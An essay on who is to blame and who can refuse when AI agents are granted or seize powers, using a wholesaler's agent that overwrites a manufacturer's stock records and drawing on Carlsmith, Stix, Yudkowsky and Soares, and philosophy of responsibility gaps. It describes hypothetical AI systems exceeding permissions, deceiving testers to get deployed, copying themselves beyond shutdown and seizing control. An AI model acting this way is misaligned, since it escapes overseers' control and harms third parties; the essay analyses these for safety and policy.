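# Blame and Control over Powers That AI Systems Are Granted or Seize

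## Two questions about an AI system's powers: who is to blame, and who could have refused

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using other software, for example to open web pages, run code, send messages or pay invoices. How much an agent can do depends partly on how capable the model is and partly on what people have connected it to. When an agent does harm through one of those connections, people usually ask who is responsible. They may mean who is to blame for the harm, or who could have prevented it by refusing or cutting the connection.

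Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to track its competitors' prices. On Tuesday the operations manager approves a live internet connection for the agent. The job could be done without one, since a clerk could download the prices every evening, but the connection saves the clerk an hour a day. At eleven on Friday night the agent finds a page on a manufacturer's website that lets any visitor edit the stock records, and it overwrites several thousand records while collecting prices. Nobody at the wholesaler is watching, and by the time somebody checks on Saturday morning, the manufacturer has shipped a few hundred wrong orders.

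Blame, in the sense that matters here, is moral responsibility for a harm that has already happened. The manager is a candidate, because she approved the connection without asking what else the agent could reach. So are the manufacturer's staff, who left the page open, and the company that developed the model. How much blame each of them deserves depends on what they knew, what they could have found out, and how much care people may fairly expect of someone in their job. (Legal liability is a separate matter again. In some areas of law a court can make the wholesaler pay even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.)

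Control is the ability of a particular party, at a particular time, to keep some form of access from the agent or to take it away. The manager had control on Tuesday, when she could have refused access with a one-line reply. She had none on Friday night if she was on a plane. The engineer on call had control at five past eleven, but only in the limited sense that she could have cut the connection if an alarm had gone off. The wholesaler's internet provider also had control, since it could have cut the line at any moment that week, but nobody would blame it.

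Control also takes two forms, withholding access from the start and retracting it afterwards. Withholding would have taken an hour of a clerk's time at the wholesaler each day. Retraction on Saturday morning stops the agent from overwriting more records, but it doesn't restore the records already overwritten or recall any orders. Retraction also requires that somebody notice the problem while the system is still within reach. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts two cases. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, whereas an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very hard to eradicate.

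Inability and unwillingness are easy to confuse here. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about advanced AI, cite both as reasons why switching an AI off may fail. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that bring in revenue, and that a smart enough AI could have code running elsewhere before its operators noticed anything. A company that won't give up the revenue still has control in the sense used here, but it has lost control if its AI is already running on strangers' computers. Their companion page on withholding, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, also begins with unwillingness. Anyone could bury the computers in concrete, they say, but an AI with no effect on the world is useless, so developers connect their systems to the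 internet instead. This claim concerns what companies choose to do and leaves open whether they could choose otherwise.

### Capability, affordance and permission

The manager gave the agent an internet connection, but its skill at finding and editing web pages came with the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) base their advice to policymakers about how people might lose control of AI systems on this difference between what is intrinsic to a system and what surrounds it. They define a capability as something the system can do under ideal conditions, when its users know how to get the best out of it and it has all the resources it needs. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings through which it can affect the world, such as internet access, a payment account or the ability to run code. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain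 way.

Their examples show how the three fit together. A model may be very good at writing persuasive emails, but it cannot use that capability on anybody without the technical means to send them. An agent may have access to a social media site and be able to read posts, but lack permission to publish any. Conversely, an agent with permission to publish cannot do so if it cannot reach the site. Some affordances also lead to others. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges, so whoever supplies that one affordance may unintentionally supply many others.

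Stix and colleagues define permission as an authorisation, but they also describe it as whether the developers have enabled the system to use its capabilities. The two can differ, because an agent told not to change records can still change them unless something, such as a read-only login, stops it. In what follows, a permission is an authorisation, whether or not any software enforces it. The wholesaler's agent had permission to read prices but not to edit anyone's stock records, and it edited them anyway because nothing prevented it.

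The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions. It uses "access" for what Stix and colleagues call affordances, keeps "permissions", and adds "criticality", meaning the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with. Criticality affects how severe the harm could be. An agent that overwrites records in a power company's control room is more serious than one that mixes up a shop's orders, though it may have been just as easy to refuse to connect it.

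Affordances are a natural place to look for control because people can usually change them one at a time. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Stix and colleagues work, has recommended auditing any proposal to change an AI system's affordances. This presupposes that somebody proposes the change and somebody else can reject it. Once training is over, there are fewer chances to refuse a capability, and nobody can revoke one by changing a password.

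### From grant to seizure

An affordance or permission is a *grant* when a person or organisation supplied it to the system, whether that was the model's developer, the business deploying it, an individual user or a public authority. A system *seizes* an affordance when it obtains one that nobody authorised it to have. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI that needed robot bodies could seize control of them by hacking or by social engineering (tricking people into giving access), or that companies might simply put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots.

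Many cases fall between a deliberate grant and a seizure. A mistaken grant is close to a deliberate one. For example, an administrator might mean to connect an agent to a copy of the customer database but connect it to the real one. The administrator supplied the access and could have withheld it, but never decided to give it. A password left in a shared folder is harder to classify. Someone put it within the agent's reach, which looks like a grant, but nobody authorised the agent to use it, which looks like seizure. The definitions overlap because a grant is defined by where the access came from and seizure by whether anyone approved it.

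Further along, a system deceives its supplier into granting it powers. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances or permissions. Carlsmith describes the same thing on a larger scale. If deployment would give an AI more influence, and influence would help it achieve its objectives, it has a reason to behave well in testing so that people deploy it. The supplier in such a case could refuse, but decides without an accurate picture of what it is agreeing to.

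A system can also exceed the scope of a grant, as the wholesaler's agent did. A person gave it the connection on purpose, but nobody had authorised what it did with that connection. In an outright seizure, nobody approved the affordance either. For example, a system exploits a flaw in a server to gain the use of it, or breaks out of the environment where its developers were training it. Carlsmith calls a breakout that brings real-world power "unintentional deployment", because the system ends up with influence although nobody decided to release it.

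It usually makes sense to ask whether each affordance was granted or seized, rather than the the whole incident, because one incident can involve both. For example, someone might deliberately give an agent a network connection, and the agent might then find a password that an engineer left exposed and use both to break into a machine. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 combine routes in much this way. Each affordance has its own supplier, or none, and its own last point at which someone could have refused it.

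Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The definition applies whether the access came through humans or the AI got it independently. But when they explain how society might reach this state, they distinguish a human-led path, on which people hand over critical affordances out of misjudgement or competitive pressure, from an AI-led path, on which a system circumvents the limits people have set.

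### Where the dispute comes from

The debate over whether this difference matters began with a much larger worry than a wholesaler's. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend, often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The phrase is slippery, because anything that must never go wrong must also go right the first time, even stepping into a lift. People don't worry much about lifts because failure is so unlikely. The worry about AI is that failure may be fairly likely and also final, and that people may learn too little from lower-stakes trials about how a system behaves once the stakes are real. Researchers could still learn a lot from some failures, for instance if they caught a weaker system trying unsuccessfully to gain power.

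One way to define "first critical try" more exactly is to tie it to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an AI would succeed if it tried to take over the world. Before any AI holds such a position, an attempt would fail, so people are safe from takeover whatever the AI's motives are. Once an AI holds one, their safety depends on the AI not making the attempt. The first critical try is the first time an AI holds such a position, and people may not know it at the time.

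In practice the line is blurry, since any attempt has some chance of success and successive systems may have better and better odds. Several systems might also be able to take over only by coordinating, or people might lose power because many systems went wrong within the same few weeks without coordinating. Refusing to grant powers is less likely to prevent these collective cases, because each supplier may grant only a modest power and never have to decide whether to grant the combined powers.

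The argument for a first critical try assumes that some AI will at some point be in a position to take over, and one can dispute that premise. A brilliant planner with no network, no money and nobody to talk to is not yet in that position, so people ask whether humans must put an AI there at all. People could in principle prevent any critical try if an AI's power came only from grants they could refuse. But if an AI could seize whatever they refused, refusal might only change how it gained power, and Yudkowsky's own list of fatal scenarios includes both authorised and unauthorised routes.

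*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) considers why anyone would choose "trust-handoff", which means letting AIs reach a position where they could ruin you if they chose to. It distinguishes this from "decision-handoff", which means letting AIs make the decisions. Small cases of trust-handoff already exist. A programmer who has a model write most of a codebase may be unable to spot a vulnerability that the model could have planted, and relies on the model not planting one. The proposed reason for trust-handoff on a world scale is that the alternatives might be worse. Leaders in an arms race on the edge of war may think that AIs would handle diplomacy and strategy better than they can, and find no way to delegate the decisions without also handing over trust.

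Carlsmith uses an analogy to illustrate the pressure to give AI systems power. Suppose scientists engineered chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, kept them in a laboratory, and found that they could design vaccines, plan military campaigns and win elections for their clients. Someone would soon use those abilities in ways that gave the chimpanzees real influence, even though the risks were obvious, and people who held back would lose out to those who did not. The analogy supports the prediction that people would find it hard to refuse, but it does not show that refusing would be impossible.

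One reader of Kokotajlo's draft objected that handoff is a spectrum, and that probably nobody will ever make a decision that feels like "I'm handing off trust now". A company's employees could together destroy it tomorrow, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed off trust to them. Carlsmith says something similar about deployment. He treats it as a single point for simplicity, but grants that it can be an ongoing process of many decisions, each giving a system somewhat more influence. The objection seems right, and it raises a problem for control in particular. If a system reaches a dangerous position through thousands of small, sensible grants of power, there may have been a chance to refuse each one but no single refusal that would have changed the outcome.

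### Blame and control side by side

Most everyday cases are much simpler, and they are enough to show that blame and control vary independently. Each case in the table below involves one party and one affordance. A party counts as able to withhold if it could have refused that affordance when the system received it.

| | Able to withhold | Not able to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **To blame** | A manager lets an agent make payments from the company account, though the job only requires it to read invoices. The agent pays a fraudster. | A developer publishes a model for anyone to download, against clear warnings. A year later a stranger connects a copy to the internet, and it does damage. |
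| **Not to blame** | A hospital administrator tests an agent thoroughly and then gives it access to the appointment system. A fault that no reasonable test would have revealed cancels a day's appointments. | A customer's bank, without telling her, lets an agent move money between accounts. The agent empties hers. |

People tend to think of cases like the manager's and the bank customer's, and if all cases were like these, one question would be enough. The hospital administrator could have refused, but she is not at fault, because she had good reason to agree. The developer has no say when the stranger connects the model, but people may still blame the developer for the earlier choice to publish it. This is *indirect blame*, or blame for a harm someone could not prevent at the time, based on an earlier choice they could have made differently. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, and they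 disagree about whether all blame must lead back to something the person controlled.

The wholesaler's manager belongs in the left-hand column because she could have refused the connection on Tuesday, and later events don't change that. She could not retract it during her Friday flight. A table for retraction would have to name a time as well as a party, since someone who can cut a connection one day may be unable to the next. Earlier choices also affect whether a party can retract a power. The developer gave up its ability to cut the stranger off when it published the model. If it had kept the model on its own servers and let customers use it from there, it could have cut the stranger off within minutes of the first complaint.

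Three inferences become tempting when people run blame and control together. All three are faulty, though each has a grain of sense in it.

- *They are to blame, so they could have stopped it.* Often they could, which is why the inference feels safe. But the developer in the table is to blame and has nothing left to switch off. A regulator who reasons this way may spend its effort on the guiltiest party and overlook a dull one, such as a hosting company, that can still act.
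- *Nobody could have stopped it, so nobody is to blame.* People who say this generally mean that nobody could have stopped it on the night. By the time the alarm goes off that may be perfectly true, and it settles nothing about the person who approved the connection earlier in the week, or the person who decided that the agent did not need an alarm.
- *The system seized it, so no human decision mattered.* Suppose the manufacturer's page had required a login and the wholesaler's agent had broken through it. The agent would then have seized its access to the stock records. It would have done so over the internet connection that the manager approved on Tuesday, to save a clerk an hour a day.

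## Whether people can be blamed only for what they controlled

Many philosophers accept some version of the principle that people deserve blame only for what they controlled. Two of the tempting inferences about AI harms rest on this principle. One is that anyone who is to blame for a harm could have stopped it, and the other is that nobody is to blame for a harm that nobody could have stopped. Whether the principle supports these inferences depends on what "control" means and on when a person must have had it.

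### Why blame seems to require control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses an example to show how closely people tie responsibility to control. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. A sandstorm has reduced visibility, signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and when an accident is no particular person's fault, society generally spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) endorses the principle that people are blameworthy only for things within their control.

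Control is one of three conditions that philosophers usually place on responsibility for an outcome. According to *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023), the person must have had the right sort of control over her action, the action must have caused the outcome, and she must have been able to foresee that it might. A hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit meets the causal condition, but she couldn't have foreseen the short circuit. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) gives a similar list and distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has causal control over a harm if she performed the action or caused the consequence. She has moral control if she can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which most adults can do and small children can't.

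Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody with enough control to be responsible for the results. With an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same is true of a candle, although its manual is unwritten. People blame the user if he burns his house down with it, but they blame the maker if it explodes.

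A machine that changes its own rules after leaving the factory fits neither half of this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings to suit the building. The failure isn't quite a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias called cases like this a *responsibility gap*. People feel that someone should answer for the harm, but nobody had enough control over the machine to be held responsible fairly. He thought society had to either live with the gap or give up the machines, and he didn't think it would give them up.

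Later writers have found the same difficulty even when the system does not learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an automated car whose behaviour depends on a driver, a manufacturer, several software firms, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. After a crash, each of them may truthfully say that they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it. Bureaucracies produced cases like this long before AI did. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes a further problem that learning creates for engineers. A certifier who has tested one aircraft of a given type can normally expect the thousandth to behave the same way. Copies of a learning system may start out identical and then diverge as they learn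 from different data, so a test of one copy is weaker evidence about the rest.

Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it didn't advertise the dangers properly. He set this aside as a different point, but it matters a great deal for powers that people grant to machines, because it shifts the question from what the lift did to somebody's decision to supply it.

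*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) argues that a person's control over an autonomous machine lies in the decision to start it. Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory where a person presses a button and the robots build a car without further help, unable to stop until they finish or fail. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute that nobody designed. Even then, Calderonio argues, they are still carrying out a program that a human started. He then takes up a case from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. Sparrow thought nobody could fairly be blamed. Calderonio thinks the commander can be, because he had control when he chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that a weapon acting by itself might make mistakes.

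This is probably the best case for tying blame to control, since it keeps the principle and avoids the gap. It also doesn't depend on Calderonio's more ambitious claim that AI systems never really act. A man who hires an assassin is to blame for the murder even though the assassin is able to act.

I would be wary, though, of how much blame the button can carry.

It is less clear how much blame that choice justifies, and Calderonio seems to give two answers. When discussing the missing part, he says it may be too much to blame the person who pressed the button for the whole outcome, which that person could neither foresee nor control. In his conclusion, he says that person has assumed full responsibility. The more cautious remark seems right, because *some* error is nearly always foreseeable. A doctor who prescribes penicillin knows that a patient might react badly, but nobody blames her for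 the reaction if she asked about allergies first. How much the commander is to blame depends on how likely the mistake was, how bad it would be, and what he did to find out.

### Blame that goes back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. People still blame him, because he could have prevented the crash while he was sober. This is the standard example of indirect blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that the person to blame need not be the one who did the harm. Someone who sabotages your car, for example, may be indirectly to blame for your crash. They also describe an industrial plant where a machine breaks down and injures a worker after the safety officers and facility managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The staff who run the plant from day to day were involved in the accident, but they have an excuse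 because the safety measures were not their job. The blame falls on the officers and managers.

Because people can be blamed indirectly, "nobody is to blame" does not follow from "nobody could have stopped it", at least as people normally use the inference. It would need the much stronger premise that nobody could have prevented the harm at any earlier time either. The opposite inference, from "somebody is to blame" to "somebody could have stopped it", has the same flaw. An investigator may blame a drunk driver for a crash because he drank beforehand, so the finding doesn't show whether he could have braked in time.

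Tracing blame back like this has limits. Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choice would lead to. A teenager who cultivates a hard manner to impress his friends can't foresee the particular cruelty he will commit as a manager twenty years later. A developer who published a model before anyone had thought of connecting such models to bank accounts might likewise have been unable to foresee the results. The developer in the earlier example ignored clear warnings, so tracing works there. Calderonio is also uneasy about long chains of events. He is inclined to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for what happens months or years later, but admits that this fits badly with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

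Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from it. An example is a developer who gives up the ability to cut users off in the hope of winning market share. But someone who is assigned responsibility under this rule isn't necessarily at fault, because a person can expect a profit and still take every reasonable care.

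### Blame without an alternative

Indirect blame still requires that the person could have prevented the harm at some point. Harry Frankfurt challenged even this requirement in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. If Jones seems about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

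Critics such as Robert Kane and David Widerker have asked how Black could know in time what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the decision was already settled, and people who think responsibility requires an open choice will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way. Philosophers have constructed many versions of the case to avoid this problem, and they still disagree about whether any succeeds.

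In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used cases like Frankfurt's to distinguish two kinds of control. A person has *regulative control* if she could have acted otherwise or brought about a different result. She has *guidance control* if her action comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. Their example is a learner in a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to, but her instructor would have steered right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She therefore has guidance control of the car but not regulative control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that blame requires only guidance control, and van de Poel and Sand follow them.

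Control over an affordance, meaning the ability to withhold it or take it back, is much closer to regulative control, because it requires an alternative. So if Fischer and Ravizza are right, someone can be to blame without having had this control.

Beckers supports this conclusion without Frankfurt's mind-reader, using a case in which two assassins shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment. Either could have held fire, and the victim would have died anyway, yet each is clearly responsible. In his analysis, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she believed that she could avoid being *responsible* for it by acting differently, whether or not she could have prevented it.

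Harms that need several contributions are harder to analyse. Van de Poel and Sand discuss three people who each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, unaware of one another, when two doses are enough to poison it. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires the outcome to depend on what the person did. Taken strictly, it makes none of the three responsible, since the other two doses would have poisoned the lake anyway. Van de Poel and Sand reject that verdict and suggest a weaker requirement, that the person's act would have made a difference in at least one possible situation, such as one where only one of the others had poured. They admit that this may be too weak.

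It may well be, but in cases like these, the principle stays true only if "control" means something so weak that a person can have it and still be unable to prevent the harm. In that sense of control, a person's guilt doesn't imply that they could have stopped the harm. The same applies to suppliers when none of them decides the outcome alone.

Suppose that, in the wholesaler's case, head office had set the software to connect the agent automatically at noon on Tuesday, whatever the manager decided. She knew nothing of this and approved the connection at ten without asking what else the agent could reach. A refusal would not have kept the agent offline. But she was still as careless as in the original case, and it would be odd if a setting she had never heard of made her less so. One could reply that she is to blame for the careless approval but not for the overwritten records. Either way,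 the fact that she is at fault doesn't show whether a refusal would have made any difference.

### Control without blame

The opposite case, control without blame, is more familiar. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks divide the reasons for withholding blame into justifications, excuses and exemptions. A person has a justification if a weightier obligation overrides the one she failed to meet, as when she breaks a promise to help a friend move because her mother urgently needs care. She has an excuse if something about the situation, such as coercion or ignorance that isn't her fault, removes the blame for an act that was still wrong. Small children have an exemption because they don't yet have enough moral control for anyone to blame them at all, and on the usual view the wholesaler's agent has an exemption too.

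Another of Matthias's examples shows how a supplier can be justified. A programmer builds a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies, for places with no experienced pathologist. He designs it to miss almost no cancers, which means it raises more false alarms. Some healthy patients will get terrifying news and perhaps large bills. He could have refused to build the system, so he controlled whether it reached those patients. But he has good reasons for accepting the false alarms, and as long as he is open about the system's limitations, it is hard to see what he did wrong.

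Coercion can also reduce people's blame for what they control. Suppose a manager threatens to sack a junior engineer unless she connects an untested agent to the payment system. The threat may excuse her, wholly or in part, though she can still refuse and may be the last person who can.

Ignorance excuses only those who couldn't reasonably have known better. Porter and colleagues note that someone can still be blamed if she takes too little care to find out whether her actions will do harm. The hospital administrator in the earlier table has an excuse because no reasonable test would have revealed the fault in her scheduling agent. The wholesaler's manager didn't know about the manufacturer's open page either, but she never asked what else the agent could reach. Both had the same power to refuse, and the difference in blame comes from what each did to find out.

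### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) and found that people tend to blame whoever was operating the system, even when that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was shut. Much of the early blame went to them.

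A drunk driver and an operator misled by an indicator light both lack control at the crucial moment, but the driver brought his condition on himself, whereas the operator did not design the control panel. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish being a proper target for blame from actually being blamed. In a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed without being a proper target. The engineer on call at the wholesaler would be an obvious candidate for such blame, since she was the only person on duty who could have cut the connection, though nobody had given her an alarm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that gaps in culpability may make this problem worse, because people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

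### Whether responsibility gaps are incoherent

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that responsibility gaps don't exist. They divide the people around an artificial agent into *operators*, who contribute directly to its decisions and actions, and *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible for the agent to act. Their "artificial agents" include companies as well as machines. The staff who carry out a company's work are its operators, but a fully autonomous machine has only enablers. When such a machine does harm, people look for an operator, find none, and conclude too quickly that nobody is to blame.

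Their main argument is meant to show that the very idea of a gap contradicts itself. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human whom anyone can blame for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
4. If there is a reason to blame someone, it is possible to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
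6. So statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The conclusion also requires that the machine itself can't be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume this for most of their paper, and the assumption is reasonable for present systems.

The argument depends most on step 4, which applies the general principle that nobody has a reason to do what is impossible ("reason implies can"). Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the principle from Bart Streumer, who defended it in *Reasons and Impossibility* (2007). One of his arguments is that people would otherwise have absurd reasons, such as a reason to travel back in time and prevent the Crusades.

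The principle that "reason implies can" looks less secure in everyday cases. Suppose a man has to repay his sister £500 on Friday but gambles the money away on Thursday. The principle implies that he has no reason to pay her on Friday, because he can't, and this seems to excuse him too easily. A defender can reply that he had good reason not to gamble on Thursday and now has a reason to start saving. This reply is fair, and it resembles the argument that the drunk driver's fault lies in an earlier choice.

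The principle may well be true, but it probably doesn't settle anything about gaps. In the ordinary sense, it is always *possible* to blame someone. The manufacturer whose stock records the agent overwrote can blame anyone it likes. For the argument to work, "possible" has to mean that somebody deserves the blame. But then steps 3 and 4 together imply that whenever blame is fitting, somebody deserves it. Believers in gaps deny this, because they think some wrongs call for blame although nobody deserves it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say they use "fitting" in a sense tied to reasons, so the contradiction depends partly on how the word is defined.

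Other definitions of a responsibility gap avoid this contradiction. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can assign under the leading theories and how much robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. Such a mismatch isn't contradictory, since either the theories or the intuitions might be wrong.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they advise checking, for each claimed gap, whether the harm was simply an accident and whether an enabler further back is to blame. They also object to a common way of arguing that there must be blame to assign. Sparrow, for example, remarks that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a war-crimes charge. They reply that a young child is a better comparison for a machine that can't respond to moral reasons. Nobody thinks blame is missing when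 a three-year-old breaks a window with a hammer, though the adult who gave him the hammer may be to blame.

### Control gaps and a supplier's control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose to study *control gaps* instead. An agent has a control gap when its causal control over what it does is poorer than the moral control it ought to possess or at least "emulate". They use "emulate" to cover machines, which may behave as if they responded to moral reasons without really doing so. Humans can have control gaps too, as a drunk driver does when alcohol impairs his ability to notice what matters and react in time.

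A control gap is a shortfall in a machine's control over its own conduct, not in a supplier's ability to cut it off. The term is easy to misread in discussions of who could have refused a machine its powers. An agent that overwrites a stranger's records has a control gap even if its owner can disconnect it in a second. If an agent controls its own conduct as well as it should, there is no gap, even when copies of it are running where nobody could switch them off. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that a gap can stay latent and never lead to an accident, so a clean record doesn't prove that an agent is free of gaps.

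The two kinds of control do meet in the remedies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close a control gap:

- make the agent a real moral agent
- give its operators enough understanding and influence to step in effectively
- build safety barriers around it
- restrict the circumstances in which it operates

Barriers and restrictions often withhold a power from an agent. Examples include software that sets hard limits on the financial risks employees can take, and rules that keep drones away from built-up areas. These measures reduce the harm that bad judgement can do without improving the judgement itself, so the agent needs less moral control to be acceptably safe.

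The proposal defines acceptable risk partly through blame, which is a weakness, at least for anyone who wants to prevent harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. They say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was morally acceptable, however tragic the result. But suppose the hidden fault in the hospital's scheduling agent will cancel a day's appointments every month. Nobody is to blame for the first cancelled day, yet it would be strange to call the risk acceptable. Anyone who learned of the fault would want the agent disconnected immediately.

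*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) revises the idea of a responsibility gap by splitting it in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. The split seems useful in practice because the two problems need different remedies. After the wholesaler's bad weekend, finding out who approved what would help with assigning blame, but it would not fix the distribution of control, because the engineer on call would still have no alarm.

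### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand accept that blame requires guidance control, but argue that responsibility for the future can extend beyond what a person controls. Responsibility for the future, in their sense, is an obligation to see to it that something happens. The director of a bus company has such an obligation for the safety of her passengers. She needs to know some way of keeping them safe, check that it is working, and be able to step in when it isn't, but she doesn't need to be able to prevent every accident. If a storm overturns a well-maintained bus with a qualified driver, she may still have met her obligation.

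A person can also take on a responsibility before having the means to meet it. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't lower the speed limit or install speed bumps, and it would be unreasonable for anyone else to hold her responsible for road safety. But she can decide to take responsibility for it, organise her neighbours and run for the city council. She doesn't have control yet, but she can reasonably expect to gain some if she tries.

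Usually nobody is obliged to gain control they lack. Van de Poel and Sand think it can become a duty when the problem is serious, when the person can help in ways others can't, or when she has a connection with the problem, for example because she is to blame for it. A developer who published a dangerous model might therefore have to look for ways to limit the damage, even though it can't recall the copies. The developer's guilt may be a reason to try to become able to stop the next harm, though it doesn't show that the developer can already do so. Van de Poel and Sand add that new control can bring new dangers, citing the worry that engineering the climate might create risks nobody can control.

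### What the Start Button argument proves

The Start Button argument does show that a person who switches on an AI system has a choice at that moment, even if the system later does something surprising. A commander who could have left a weapon switched off can't escape blame just by pointing out that it picked its own target.

The choice may no longer exist after activation. Calderonio maintains that the human keeps control over the machine, because it will always need another input to start again. But by his own description, the factory can't stop once it has started, so the person's remaining control is only over the next car. That control matters a lot if each cycle takes an hour, but much less if a cycle lasts for months or if the system can press the button for the next one itself.

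Refusing to start the system might not have kept it from getting the powers it used. Calderonio says that nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, which is true of a factory with one button and one person to press it. In many organisations, a colleague would have pressed it soon afterwards. Switching a system on is also only one of the decisions that give it its powers. Other people may give it some affordances later, and it may gain others that nobody gave it. If the wholesaler's agent had broken through a login to reach the stock records, the Start Button argument would lead back to whoever set the agent running, and she might deserve some blame. But it would not lead to anyone who had been asked for access to those records and could have refused.

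## The view that humans can refuse or take back whatever they grant

An AI system can do harm only through the powers it has, and people grant many of those powers. One response to the risks of AI is therefore to grant fewer powers and take back any that prove dangerous. If people can always do this, how capable AI systems become matters much less.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its effects to be profound, but they think people will have time to shape them, because both benefits and harms come from putting AI to use, which usually takes organisations a long time. They argue that people can keep AI systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe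 and that policy should concentrate on this, though they don't claim that everyone can refuse every power.

### Why limit power and not capability

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI might escape human control: capable systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and people then lose control of them. Writers who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) usually doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have goals that match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first step is the better place to intervene, though they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Power also depends on affordances (what a system's environment allows it to do), which people can restrict even while capabilities grow.

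Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from how organisations adopt technology. A system has to work reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything that matters.

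They also point to methods engineers already use on other software. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program or an employee gets only the access the task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset safety limit, and fail-safes put it into a safe state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible, which would have let the manufacturer restore its records. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a very limited role for having a person approve every action. They expect the person either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose out to competitors who skip the check.

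A blunter sceptic, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, advises anyone who notices an AI making paper clips to pull the plug, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns all the world's resources into paper clips. The same writer worries about scale, though, because AI can act faster and in greater volume than anything before it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop goals of their own. If that's right, a system would have no reason to resist losing a power, although its owners might still grant it carelessly.

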